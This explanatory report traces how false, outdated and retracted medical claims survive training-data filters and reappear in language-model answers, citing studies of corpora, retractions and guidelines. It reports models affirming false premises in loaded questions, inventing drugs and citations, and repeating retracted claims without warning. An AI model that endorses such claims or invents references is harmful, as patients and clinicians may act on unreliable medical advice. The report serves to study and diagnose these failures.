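# False and harmful medical content that survives data filtering and reappears in the answers of language models

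## How text becomes a medical answer, and where errors enter

A large language model learns statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to write new text. Patients ask such models about symptoms and drugs, and clinicians use them to summarise notes or look up treatments. More than 40 million people use ChatGPT for health information, according to *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, an article on a nursing website. Much of the text these models learn from comes from the open web, where sound medical advice appears alongside myths, superseded guidelines, retracted papers and advertising for supplements. Developers filter the text first, but some false claims remain, and a model can repeat them to a patient. Other false claims enter later, through the user's question or a page that the system looks up.

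### From web page to answer

Few developers publish their training text, and those that do provide the clearest view of the process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building a family of open models at the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle.

A language model learns from a collection of text called a training corpus. Most of Olmo 3's corpus came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which supplied 252.6 billion documents dating up to the end of 2024. Olmo 3's developers then applied corpus filters, the rules and classifiers used to remove text before training. These removed pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages of extreme length, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English, leaving 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates cut the number to 9.7 billion. Among near-identical pages,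 the developers kept the one with the latest crawl date, though a later crawl date doesn't guarantee newer advice.

Another classifier scored the remaining pages for quality. The team trained it on explanatory answers and chatbot conversations as examples of good text, and on a sample of ordinary web text as examples of bad text, so a high score means that a page resembles a helpful explanation. The team then left out low-scoring pages and repeated high-scoring ones, up to seven times in one example that Ettinger and colleagues give. None of these steps compares statements with medical evidence, so a fluent, well-organised page in favour of magnet therapy for arthritis could score highly and be repeated.

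Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, comes next. For Olmo 3 it covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads and predicts. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this by minimising the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. The formula doesn't include whether the text is true, so if a page continues "magnet therapy" with "relieves arthritis", the procedure adjusts the model just as it would for a correct sentence.

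A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, turns it into an assistant. The Olmo team first trained the model to imitate sample answers and then to prefer the better of two answers. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers of medical models often add a round of training on medical text.

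Two more components, retrieval and guardrails, can act while the system is in use. Retrieval looks up documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model as context. A guardrail is a separate model or rule that screens questions or answers. At each stage, a false claim can enter or the developer can stop one, and at most stages both are possible.

| Stage | How a false claim gets in | What can stop it |
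|---|---|---|
| Collecting the corpus | The crawl copies a page that contains it, or someone plants it there on purpose (data poisoning) | Leaving out unreliable sites |
| Corpus filtering | The page passes the tests for spam, language and style | A filter that examines the claim itself |
| Pretraining | The model combines true fragments into a false statement | Little, beyond the choice of text |
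| Fine-tuning | The example answers contain it | Expert review of the examples, training on corrections |
| Question or clinical note | The user or the note states it | An answer that corrects the premise |
| Retrieval | The search returns a page that contains it | Searching only vetted sources |
| Delivery of the answer | The guardrail misses it | A better guardrail, or a clinician who checks |

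### Kinds of bad medical content

Plain falsehood, such as the claim that magnets treat arthritis, is only one of the things that a medical filter would have to catch.

Outdated advice was right, or at least standard, when it was written. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the causes of model error, since guidelines change and a model that learns from old records may recommend ineffective treatments. Dates can differ even within one corpus. Olmo 3's web pages run to December 2024, but its copy of Wikipedia ends in March 2023. A filter can rarely detect outdated advice from wording alone and would need information about what has replaced it.

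A copy of a paper saved before its retraction carries no warning. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* describes a recent case in which researchers made up an illness, "bixonimania", and placed fake reports about it on a preprint server, a site for papers that have not been peer reviewed. Three researchers at a medical institute in India then cited the reports as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted their paper. A crawler that visited between publication and retraction would have collected a journal article that treated the made-up disease as real.

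Medical text can be biased even when every sentence in it is true. If it mostly describes common diseases, or patients in wealthy countries, a model trained on it learns a skewed picture of who falls ill and how. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model answering that patients of a certain background "rarely develop" a condition, when the patient's symptoms called for further investigation.

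True statements can also be dangerous out of context. Kim and colleagues reproduce a case in which a model recommended tetracycline for a woman with suspected Lyme disease who was 28 weeks pregnant. A web page saying that tetracyclines treat Lyme disease is correct, but amoxicillin was the safe choice for this patient. Fact-checking the page would not have prevented the answer, because the error lies in applying the page to her.

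Abusive or inappropriate content, such as mockery of patients or sexual material on a page about anatomy, is harmful whether or not it is true. Ordinary filters handle this kind of content best, though imperfectly, because they can often detect it from a site's address or vocabulary.

### Inherited, invented and adopted errors

The categories above describe text. We also need to know where a model's wrong answer came from, because that determines which remedy could work.

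An inherited error is a false claim that a model repeats because its training text contained it. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) compared several models' answers on disputed medical claims with the documents in open training corpora. "Fluoridated drinking water increases cancer risk" and "magnet therapy is effective for arthritis" had the largest share of supporting documents. Three small, older models, Alpaca, Flan T5 and OLMo Instruct, denied neither claim. This match between corpus and answers is consistent with inherited error, but a correlation across three models does not prove it.

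An invented error is a false claim that a model produces even though no training text stated it. Most researchers call this a hallucination. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a model asked about a nonexistent drug recommends "Penmerol", a name with no clinical basis. Real chatbots have also described body parts that do not exist, according to the 2026 hazard report by ECRI, a patient-safety organisation.

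An adopted error is a false claim that a model takes from the question, a clinical note or a retrieved page. If a patient asks how many hours a day to wear a magnetic bracelet for arthritis and the model answers "eight", it has adopted the false premise that the bracelet helps.

When a model supports a false medical claim, it may have inherited the claim from its training data, it may be following the wording of the question, or both. *Diagnosing our datasets* tested medically adapted models, and 17% of their answers supported the disputed claims when the question was direct, compared with 27% when the question took the claim for granted. A single supportive answer to a loaded question therefore doesn't show whether the model would have said the same if asked directly.

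Search makes the origin of an error even harder to trace. In April 2024, Microsoft's Bing Copilot was describing bixonimania as a real condition. It may have retrieved the fake reports through a live search (an adopted error), or a model may have learned them in training (an inherited one), but the user sees the same sentence either way.

Searching a model's training data could help show whether the model learned a false claim or made it up. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for hallucination, does not count an output as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can search the training data to apply this rule. Even if a search finds the claim, that shows only that the model could have learned it from the data, not that the data caused the answer.

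Repeating a question gives a partial clue to whether a model learned a wrong answer from its training data or invented it. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes how a model's answers tend to contradict one another when it lacks the knowledge to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different titles for the same doctoral dissertation, all wrong. A wrong answer that stays the same looks more like something learned. But the clue is weak, because a corpus that contains both a myth and its refutation could also yield varying answers, and a model can invent the same answer twice.

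Published figures also blur the three origins of error, because researchers define the categories differently. Kim and colleagues define medical hallucination as any misleading medical content from a model, which covers all three. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) separates errors, misinformation and hallucination but lets hallucination overlap with the other two. A medical model's "hallucination rate" may therefore be a poor guide to how many of its errors a cleaner corpus would have prevented.

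### Why clean text would not end all errors

A filter that removed every false sentence before pretraining would eliminate inherited errors but not invented ones, and there is a mathematical argument for why invented errors would continue.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied arbitrary facts, which no rule or pattern predicts. The dose that one patient received in one published case report would be a medical example. No corpus contains all such facts, and the share of facts that appear exactly once gives a good estimate of how much is missing: it is close to the probability that the next fact one meets will be new. Now take a model that is calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur in real text. It must reserve about that much probability for facts absent from its corpus. But it has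 no way to tell which of the unseen candidates are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of the reserved probability lands on falsehoods. In the simplest version of the result, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ one-off share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

where *n* is the number of training documents and the one-off share is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*. For a large corpus the last two terms are usually tiny.

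The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and at most one fact per document, that the documents are independent samples from a world that does not change, that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others, and that the model writes without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala add that real text, with many facts per document, might lower the minimum. The bound also does not cover facts that appear many times. It therefore does not explain why models invent references to medical papers, since most papers are listed in several indexes and bibliographies. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may cause such errors.

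Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reached a similar conclusion by a more general route, which also allows for prompts and for training text that includes "I don't know". They turned the model into a judge of truth. Take a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as in the corpus, and half are falsehoods picked at random from *E* plausible ones. The judge accepts an item if the model would write it with a probability above 1/*E*. Then

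rate of false output ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − *V*/*E* − δ

where *V* is the number of valid texts and δ measures miscalibration at that threshold.

The factor of two arises because a falsehood above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/*E* in the model's output but a weight of only 1/(2*E*) in the test. Below the threshold, calibration means that the model gives these texts about as much total probability as they have in real text. Valid texts can account for at most *V*/*E* of it, and falsehoods make up the rest. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if δ were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions. For example, each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the corpus, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

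This proof, too, assumes error-free text and a clean division between valid and false statements. Kalai and colleagues treat falsehoods in the corpus as a separate cause of error. They expect these falsehoods to raise the error rate further but do not analyse the effect formally. Neither result gives an error rate for medical questions or shows that errors are inevitable in a finished product. A system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would avoid them.

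Fine-tuning could move models in that direction, but the usual tests reward guessing, because most give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four models answer each of 4,326 general factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, their scores imply that wrong answers fell from 44% of the questions to 14%, while correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank the abstaining version below the original, even though it made about a third as many errors.

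## False medical claims in open training corpora

Real training corpora contain falsehoods, although the proofs that models must invent some errors assume a corpus without any. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Furong Jia, David Sontag and Monica Agrawal searched three public corpora for twelve disputed or debunked medical claims, such as that vaccines cause autism, and then asked language models about the same claims. The corpora were Dolma (2.3 trillion tokens), RedPajama (1.2 trillion) and C4 (about 150 billion). Most of their text comes from web pages that had passed filters, but those filters did not check medical claims.

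### Counting documents for and against a claim

The team could not read every relevant page, so it took samples. A search tool called What's In My Big Data? first found all documents that contain both keywords for a claim, for example "vaccines" and "autism". Many of these are unrelated to the claim, because a long page can mention vaccines at the top and autism at the bottom. The team therefore kept only documents with the two keywords within 200 characters of each other, up to 100 per claim. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, then labelled each document as supporting the claim, opposing it or unclear.

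The labels give a support ratio, which leaves out the unclear documents:

support ratio = supporting ÷ (supporting + opposing)

They also give an estimate of how many supporting documents the whole corpus contains:

supporting documents in the corpus ≈ supporting ÷ (supporting + opposing + unclear) × close rate × matches

Here "matches" is the number of documents that contain both keywords anywhere, and the close rate is the share of examined documents in which the keywords appear close together.

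In an invented example, GPT-4o labels 30 documents as supporting a claim, 60 as opposing it and 10 as unclear. The support ratio excludes the unclear documents, so it is 30 ÷ 90, or 33%. The estimated number of supporting documents uses the share of all 100 labeled documents, which is 0.3. If the close rate is 0.2 and 50,000 documents contain both keywords, the estimate is 0.3 × 0.2 × 50,000, or 3,000.

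Estimates from samples this small are imprecise. In the invented example, the usual 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 24% to 43%, so the estimated 3,000 documents could be anywhere between 2,100 and 3,900, even if the close rate is exactly right. The real samples often contained fewer useful documents than this one, because GPT-4o labelled a substantial share as unclear. The team found that most of the unclear documents were low-quality pages, such as long lists of terms, and many were near-copies of one another.

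The keyword search also misses some documents. For example, a page that blames "the MMR jab" for a child's "regression" endorses the vaccine claim without using either keyword.

### Support for the twelve claims

The table gives the support ratio for each claim, with the estimated number of supporting documents in brackets. Gerson therapy is a regimen of juices and coffee enemas, chelation is a treatment for metal poisoning, and MMS is a bleach solution that sellers promote as a cure.

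| Claim | Dolma | C4 | RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy helps arthritis | 66% (330) | 95% (45) | 54% (83) |
| Fluoride causes cancer | 61% (5,000) | 75% (130) | 56% (3,300) |
| Gerson therapy treats cancer | 52% (7,200) | 50% (150) | 57% (1,800) |
| Antiperspirant causes breast cancer | 43% (1,800) | 54% (30) | 47% (470) |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% (46,000) | 44% (700) | 25% (19,000) |
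| Ivermectin treats COVID-19 | 30% (27,000) | – | 35% (7,700) |
| Masks reduce oxygen levels | 29% (390) | 0% (0) | 33% (52) |
| Chelation treats autism | 23% (990) | 44% (45) | 24% (550) |
| Chelation treats cancer | 20% (780) | 19% (24) | 0% (0) |
| 5G causes COVID-19 | 13% (7,000) | – | 4% (1,100) |
| MMS treats autism | 6% (120) | 58% (8) | 5% (66) |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% (330) | 4% (1) | 10% (390) |

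The claim with the most supporting documents has a ratio well below the highest. Dolma contains about 46,000 documents that link vaccines to autism, but a ratio of 31% implies that roughly 102,000 others reject the link. Magnet therapy has only about 330 supporting documents and about 170 opposing ones. Journalists, doctors and fact-checkers write about vaccine myths, but hardly anyone publishes refutations of claims about magnetic bracelets.

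Some of the most extreme ratios come from C4, the smallest corpus, and are based on very little text. The 58% for MMS, for example, corresponds to about eight documents. C4 also predates the pandemic, which explains the two gaps in its column. Most of the C4 pages that mention masks and oxygen are about things like spa treatments.

Even the larger numbers are tiny compared with a whole corpus. At 1,000 tokens each, the 46,000 documents on vaccines and autism would make up 0.002% of Dolma. A developer who checked a random sample of pages would almost certainly see none of them. But what a model learns about vaccines probably depends more on the balance of true and false claims in the pages about vaccines than on those pages' share of the corpus.

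False text can also deny something true. The team checked how documents treated the statement that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is safe and effective at preventing measles. Of the documents in Dolma that took a position on it, 17% rejected it, largely based on personal anecdotes. A filter built around a list of popular myths could miss these documents.

Most of the support for the false claims in Dolma came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles. Research papers, clinicians' forums and medical encyclopedias contributed very little. GPT-4o also classified these sources, using each page's address and first 5,000 characters. Dropping blogs and commercial sites from the corpus would also remove pages that explain the abbreviations clinicians use in notes. *Diagnosing our datasets* reports that personal blogs supplied 36% of the sampled documents that explain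 "trach" (tracheotomy), and commercial sites supplied 48% of those for "inh" (inhalation).

### What the models answered

The team asked four general models two questions about each claim. The direct question was "Is there any evidence that X causes Y?", and the loaded question, "How does X cause Y?", assumed the claim was true. The models were Alpaca, Flan T5, OLMo Instruct and LLaMA 3.1 Instruct, all small models with 7 to 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One of the researchers then sorted the answers by hand.

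The models supported the claim in 10% of answers to direct questions and 31% of answers to loaded ones. They denied it in 85% and 54%, respectively, and the remaining answers were neutral. If each model answered each question once, there were 48 answers to each type of question, so support rose from about five answers to about fifteen. The medically adapted models, with 17% and 27%, still had the problem despite their extra medical text. They also differ from the general models in size and origin, so comparing the two sets of figures does not isolate the effect of that text.

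The wording of a question can change a model's answer. All four general models correctly replied that no reliable evidence supports chelation as a cancer treatment. But when asked how chelation treats cancer, Flan T5 stated that doctors use it for cancer, while Alpaca and LLaMA 3.1 hinted that it might work before mentioning the lack of evidence. All four also denied that vaccines contain microchips, but Alpaca and Flan T5 gave technical-sounding explanations when asked how they do. The models could produce the right answer in these cases, so missing knowledge can't fully explain the wrong ones.

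The researchers then tested whether the corpus predicts the answers. They scored each denial 0, each neutral answer 1 and each supportive answer 2, and compared the totals with the two corpus figures. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.28 for the support ratio and −0.20 for the estimated number of supporting documents. The team concludes that the ratio was the better predictor but describes neither correlation as strong. With only twelve claims, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

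Splitting the claims into halves by support ratio gave a similar result. Alpaca's average score was 0.5 for the half with lower ratios and 1.5 for the half with higher ratios. OLMo's averages were 0.33 and 0.67. With six claims in each half, OLMo's difference amounts to two points in total, which a single supportive answer would produce. Splitting by number of supporting documents gave no difference for OLMo, and Alpaca scored lower on the claims with more supporting documents.

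Alpaca, Flan T5 and OLMo Instruct failed to deny the claims about fluoride and magnets, which is consistent with the ratios in Dolma and C4, where these two claims rank highest. In RedPajama, the corpus behind Alpaca, Gerson therapy has a slightly higher ratio than either claim, although differences of one to three percentage points mean little with samples of this size.

Fine-tuning could also produce the same pattern. Notorious myths, such as the one about vaccines and autism, attract refutations on the web, and developers are also more likely to include them in fine-tuning examples. A model might then reject the vaccine myth because its fine-tuning covered it and accept the magnet myth because its fine-tuning did not. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on corpora with different ratios. The study also relied on GPT-4o to judge what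 each document supports. The team found 98% agreement between GPT-4o and human annotators on 50 examples, but those examples involved grading answers about abbreviations, which is easier than deciding whether a rambling blog post endorses a cancer cure.

The link between corpus and model was much stronger for the abbreviations themselves, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.72 between the estimated number of documents that explain an abbreviation and a model's accuracy on it. "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) occurs 10,766 times in one hospital's discharge notes, but only 12 documents in Dolma explain it, and every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it wrong. One likely reason the raw count predicts accuracy here but not for disputed claims is that people don't publish rebuttals of an abbreviation's meaning.

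### Retracted papers

Research papers gave little support to the twelve claims, but the claims were popular myths, which journals rarely endorse. Journals do publish other errors, and a developer who trusts journals more than blogs will include those errors in the training data.

A model can learn about a retraction only if the notice is in the corpus and training connects it with the paper. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles from various fields and asked whether each had been retracted. The test favoured the models, because the articles had received a great deal of attention online and were all retracted before October 2023, while the models' training text ran to at least mid-2024. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions,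 Google's Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%.

The models had learned something about retractions, because they rarely called a sound paper retracted. In a comparison set of 34,070 articles, only 55 of about 49,000 usable answers did so. All three models also recognised the same 14 retractions, where chance would predict agreement on fewer than one. But the reasons they gave were usually partly or entirely wrong. When a model answered "no", it often explained that the abstract did not mention a retraction, so it may only have searched the text it was given. With a different prompt, the models might have recognised more retractions. Thelwall suggests that the models either lose the information about a retraction or store it in a form that a title and abstract do not retrieve.

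Models seem unreliable at spotting bad papers without the notice. Thelwall asked the same models whether articles contained clear methodological errors, and for a healthcare journal they answered yes in 86% to 99% of their usable replies. A corpus filter based on these answers would discard most of that journal's articles. Thelwall checked 30 articles by hand and found that some of the alleged errors were not errors and others were real but minor, such as a missing decimal point. Two were plausible but too complex to confirm.

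An earlier study, *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025), tested whether GPT-4o mini repeats claims from retracted papers. The model first rated the quality of 217 prominent articles 30 times each, most of them retracted and the rest corrected or under suspicion. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The researchers then asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from the retracted articles was true. About two-thirds of the answers called the claim true, partly true or consistent with research, and only 1% called it false.

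All 61 claims had appeared in retracted papers, and for all but three, the retraction came before the model's training data cutoff. A retraction does not prove that a claim is false, since other studies may support it, and the researchers could not check most of the 61. At least one was certainly wrong. This claim, about the earliest known species of cheetah, was based on a forged fossil, and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012.

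GPT-4o mini's answers consistently cast doubt on only five of the 61 claims. Three were about COVID-19 (ivermectin, face masks and vaccination), and the other two also concerned health. This resembles the Dolma counts, where heavily publicised myths come with plenty of refutation. As with those myths, either the amount of text about COVID-19 or deliberate safety training could explain the result.

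Tests of commercial chatbots give mixed results. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) turned the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers into questions of the form "Which study concludes that …?" ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on a retracted paper, and about half of all its answers carried a warning. Grok 3 used retracted papers about as often but warned in only 32 answers. DeepSeek-V3 used only one, but 82 of its 93 answers cited references it had invented. It was reasonable for the chatbots to name a retracted paper, since the questions practically asked for it, but they should have included a warning.

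Newer tools still make mistakes about retracted papers. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted articles. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight articles. Three products marketed specifically for research did not do so for any article. The scoring was strict, and an answer that described a paper as "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong. Labenbacher and colleagues could not determine why the tools failed. Some of the tools look papers up when a user asks, so the fault may lie in their databases rather than in any training corpus. Thelwall's offline test is better evidence of what models retain from training alone.

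### Superseded reviews and guidelines

Unlike retracted work, outdated advice is not withdrawn. An old review stays in the literature as a legitimate publication, and later reviews cite it.

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) measured how often outdated medical conclusions lead models to give wrong answers. They used reviews from Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses the research on medical questions and updates many of its reviews. Of 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, 512 had received a different verdict in a later review. In 2011, for example, reviewers found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019, they had concluded that the drugs may help a little.

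Eight models then had to choose between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information" for each of the 512 questions. Between 32% and 41% of their answers matched the outdated verdict, while random guessing among the three options would match it about a third of the time. Six of the eight models, including GPT-4o, scored better against the old verdicts than against the new ones, but by less than five points out of 100. Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 scored better against the new ones. Vladika and colleagues write that all eight models consistently rely on outdated knowledge, but their figures are too weak to support that claim. The old verdicts also include many more cases of "not enough information" (237, compared with 160 among the new ones), so a model that chooses this answer out of caution will appear outdated.

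Their search of the training corpus, Dolma, is more informative. The number of times a Cochrane review's title appears there falls almost steadily with the year of publication. Older reviews have had longer to spread through news stories, websites and other papers, so a newer review appears less often even if it was published well before the crawl. On the full set of 16,501 questions, the models' average scores were also lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before. Still, OLMo 2, the model trained on Dolma, was one of the two that did better on the new verdicts, so frequent mentions of old reviews do not alone determine a model's answers. Cochrane also often keeps the same title when it updates a review, so a search by title cannot separate the old version from the new.

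The simplest reason a model gives an outdated answer is that the new advice appeared after its training. In *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 in April 2024, a few days after the World Health Organization replaced its 2015 guideline on chronic hepatitis B. They wrote five patient cases for which the old and new guidelines give different advice. In one, a man has raised liver enzymes and 3,000 international units of viral DNA per millilitre of blood. The new guideline lowered the treatment threshold from 20,000 units to 2,000, so he now qualifies.

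Seven physicians rated the answers. GPT-4's advice agreed with the new guideline in 51% of ratings when the question was asked alone, and mostly followed the 2015 version. Agreement rose to 91% when the new guideline was attached to the question. These percentages come from only five cases and one old model, but the mechanism is not in doubt. The 2015 text was correct when GPT-4 learned from it, and a corpus filter could not have checked it against a guideline that the World Health Organization had not yet published.

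*Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* (Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki, 2025), a study of LLM answers to questions about neurology guidelines, includes an answer that relied on a 2010 protocol for determining brain death. That protocol no longer matches the guidance of the American Academy of Neurology. Such an error can have serious consequences, and a reader who doesn't know the current protocol can't notice it.

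### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

A language model's errors are usually hard to trace to its training corpus, but the link is easier to see when the error is a meaningless phrase. "Vegetative electron microscopy", which names no real laboratory technique, has appeared in about two dozen scientific papers, and several language models produce it.

A Russian chemist noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a paper on wastewater and reported it in November 2022 on PubPeer, a site where scientists comment on published work. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that covers retractions, the software engineer Alexander Magazinov then found a possible origin in a two-column article from 1959. The word "vegetative" in the left column is directly across from "electron microscopy" in the right, so software that reads straight across the page joins them.

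Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, point to a second source of the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 used it in English captions and abstracts, probably because of a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a very common technique. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. The phrase could therefore have reached the web by two independent routes.

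Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the erroneous phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by having them continue snippets from the original papers. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error was still present in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl, the web archive that also supplied most of Olmo 3's corpus, as the most likely source.

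This is good evidence that the model inherited the error, since a model is very unlikely to arrive at the phrase by chance. It is weaker evidence of harm, because a snippet from the original paper is a strong cue, and a model that completes it may never use the phrase when a student asks about microscopes. The link to Common Crawl is also inferred, because OpenAI has not published its training data.

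Magazinov suspects that a model picked up the phrase and wrote it into text that other authors then copied. If so, the error passed from a bad scan into a model, then into journals, and then into the pages that the next crawl collects. The papers from 2017 and 2019 show that people could also make the mistake without AI, so AI may not have caused the rise in the 2020s.

Journals have been slow to remove the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Springer Nature retracted a paper on wastewater in 2024, citing nonstandard phrases among other concerns. Elsevier at first defended the wording in another paper as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the sample was bacterial cellulose. It later issued a correction.

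A filter that deleted every page containing these three words would also delete the articles that expose the mistake, including Snoswell and colleagues' own. It would work only because someone had already noticed the phrase.

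## How corpus filters work and what they let through

Most corpus filters target junk such as spam, pornography, broken text and duplicates, not false statements. *CORTEX* (2026), a paper on organising web text, compares several filtering pipelines and lists C4 and DCLM as having no test for factual accuracy. Olmo 3's developers closely followed the DCLM recipe.

Developers mostly choose filters by how well models trained on the filtered text score on general tests. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how the AI company Hugging Face built FineWeb, an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens. The team trained more than 70 small models on differently filtered text and compared them on eight tests of common sense, science and general knowledge. A filter that removed medical myths would probably improve these scores very little, because the myths make up a small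 share of the text.

### The usual steps

Suppose a shop that sells magnetic bracelets publishes an article claiming they relieve arthritis. The claim is false, but the article is polite, well organised, 800 words long and in correct English.

The first filter usually checks only the web address. Many developers use the UT1 blocklist, which schools use to control internet access. Its adult section alone had about 3.7 million entries, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022). *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-first model, lists malware, phishing and fake news among its other categories. The blocklist might therefore block a notorious hoax site, but the bracelet shop passes unless someone has listed its address. The UT1 filter in *FLUX* (2026) removed only 0.26% of the tokens in a sample from a 2025 crawl.

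The next filters apply rules on length, symbols, repetition and language, like those used for Olmo 3. C4's developers also dropped every line without a final punctuation mark, a rule that removed about 30% of the tokens when Penedo and colleagues tried it. The bracelet article passes all of these tests because it consists of ordinary sentences, while a hospital's dosing table, which is mostly numbers and fragments, might fail. Olmo 3's developers also removed academic documents that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers, but a retracted paper written mainly in prose would pass.

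Developers then remove duplicates. To find near-copies, Penedo and colleagues broke each page into overlapping five-word sequences and computed 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as copies if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. Let *s* be the number of sequences that appear in both pages, divided by the number that appear in either. Each fingerprint then matches with probability *s*, so

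probability of counting two pages as copies = 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

This probability is above 99.9% when *s* is 0.9, about 77% when *s* is 0.75 and only 5% when *s* is 0.5. If other shops copy the bracelet article word for word, the filter keeps one copy, but if they reword it, every version can remain. Suppose 50 hospitals post the same leaflet advising against magnetic bracelets, while 50 customers each write their own enthusiastic review. The filter keeps one leaflet and all 50 reviews, so removing duplicates could raise the claim's support ratio.

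Removing more duplicates doesn't always improve a corpus. When Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb, they first removed copies across all 96 crawl snapshots, starting with the newest. In a snapshot from 2013, the 10% of text that survived was worse than the 90% they had removed and contained more advertising and incoherent lists of keywords. They therefore removed duplicates only within each snapshot, so an article that stays online for years can appear in FineWeb many times.

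Quality classifiers select pages that resemble good text. For FineWeb-Edu, a smaller version of FineWeb, a language model rated sample pages for educational value, and a classifier learned to predict the ratings. Pages that scored at least 3 contain 1.3 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), and pages that scored at least 2 contain 5.4 trillion. The bracelet article could score well with this classifier, as it could with Olmo 3's. For *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025), Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy searched part of the lower-threshold version and found a page headed "Japanese Data Show Vaccines Cause Autism".

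Toxicity classifiers screen for insults, hatred, threats or sexual content, and usually remove only a small part of a corpus. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on Portuguese models, reports that 2.9 million documents were set aside for toxicity and 372 million were kept. The bracelet article is polite and contains nothing these classifiers screen for. An angry but accurate post by someone whose mother stopped her arthritis medicine after buying a bracelet might get a higher toxicity score.

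Newer models still rely on these methods. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, including web pages from as late as October 2025. Its developers filtered by web address, language, repetition and quality, and used a classifier for sensitive content. *MobileLLM-R2* (November 2026) reuses Olmo 3's web text, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu with their original quality filters, so a false article that got past those filters can reach this model too. Its developers also score each text by its estimated effect on the abilities they want the model to have, which could help against medical myths if those abilities included medical accuracy.

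### How much Olmo 3's filters removed

Ettinger and colleagues give figures for each filtering step, from 252.6 billion web pages at the start to 3.15 billion after the final selection by topic and quality.

| Step | Pages removed (billions) |
|---|---|
| Banned words in the address | 2.3 |
| Too short or too long | 103.4 |
| Too many symbols or too few letters | 56.5 |
| Repetition within the page | 32.1 |
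| Little left after deleting stock phrases and lines of numbers | 7.1 |
| Not in English | 6.2 |
| Too many suspicious sentences | 9.3 |
| Exact copies of other pages | 25.9 |
| Near-copies of other pages | 3.0 |
| Passages repeated across pages | 0.1 |
| Selection by topic and quality | 6.5 |

The figures don't add up exactly, because of rounding and because the developers seem to have used a slightly higher starting number for the first seven rows. Still, only about one page in 80 reached training. "Suspicious" sentences are those with many capitalised words or patterns typical of web debris. The step that removes repeated passages dropped few whole pages but cut 14% of the remaining text.

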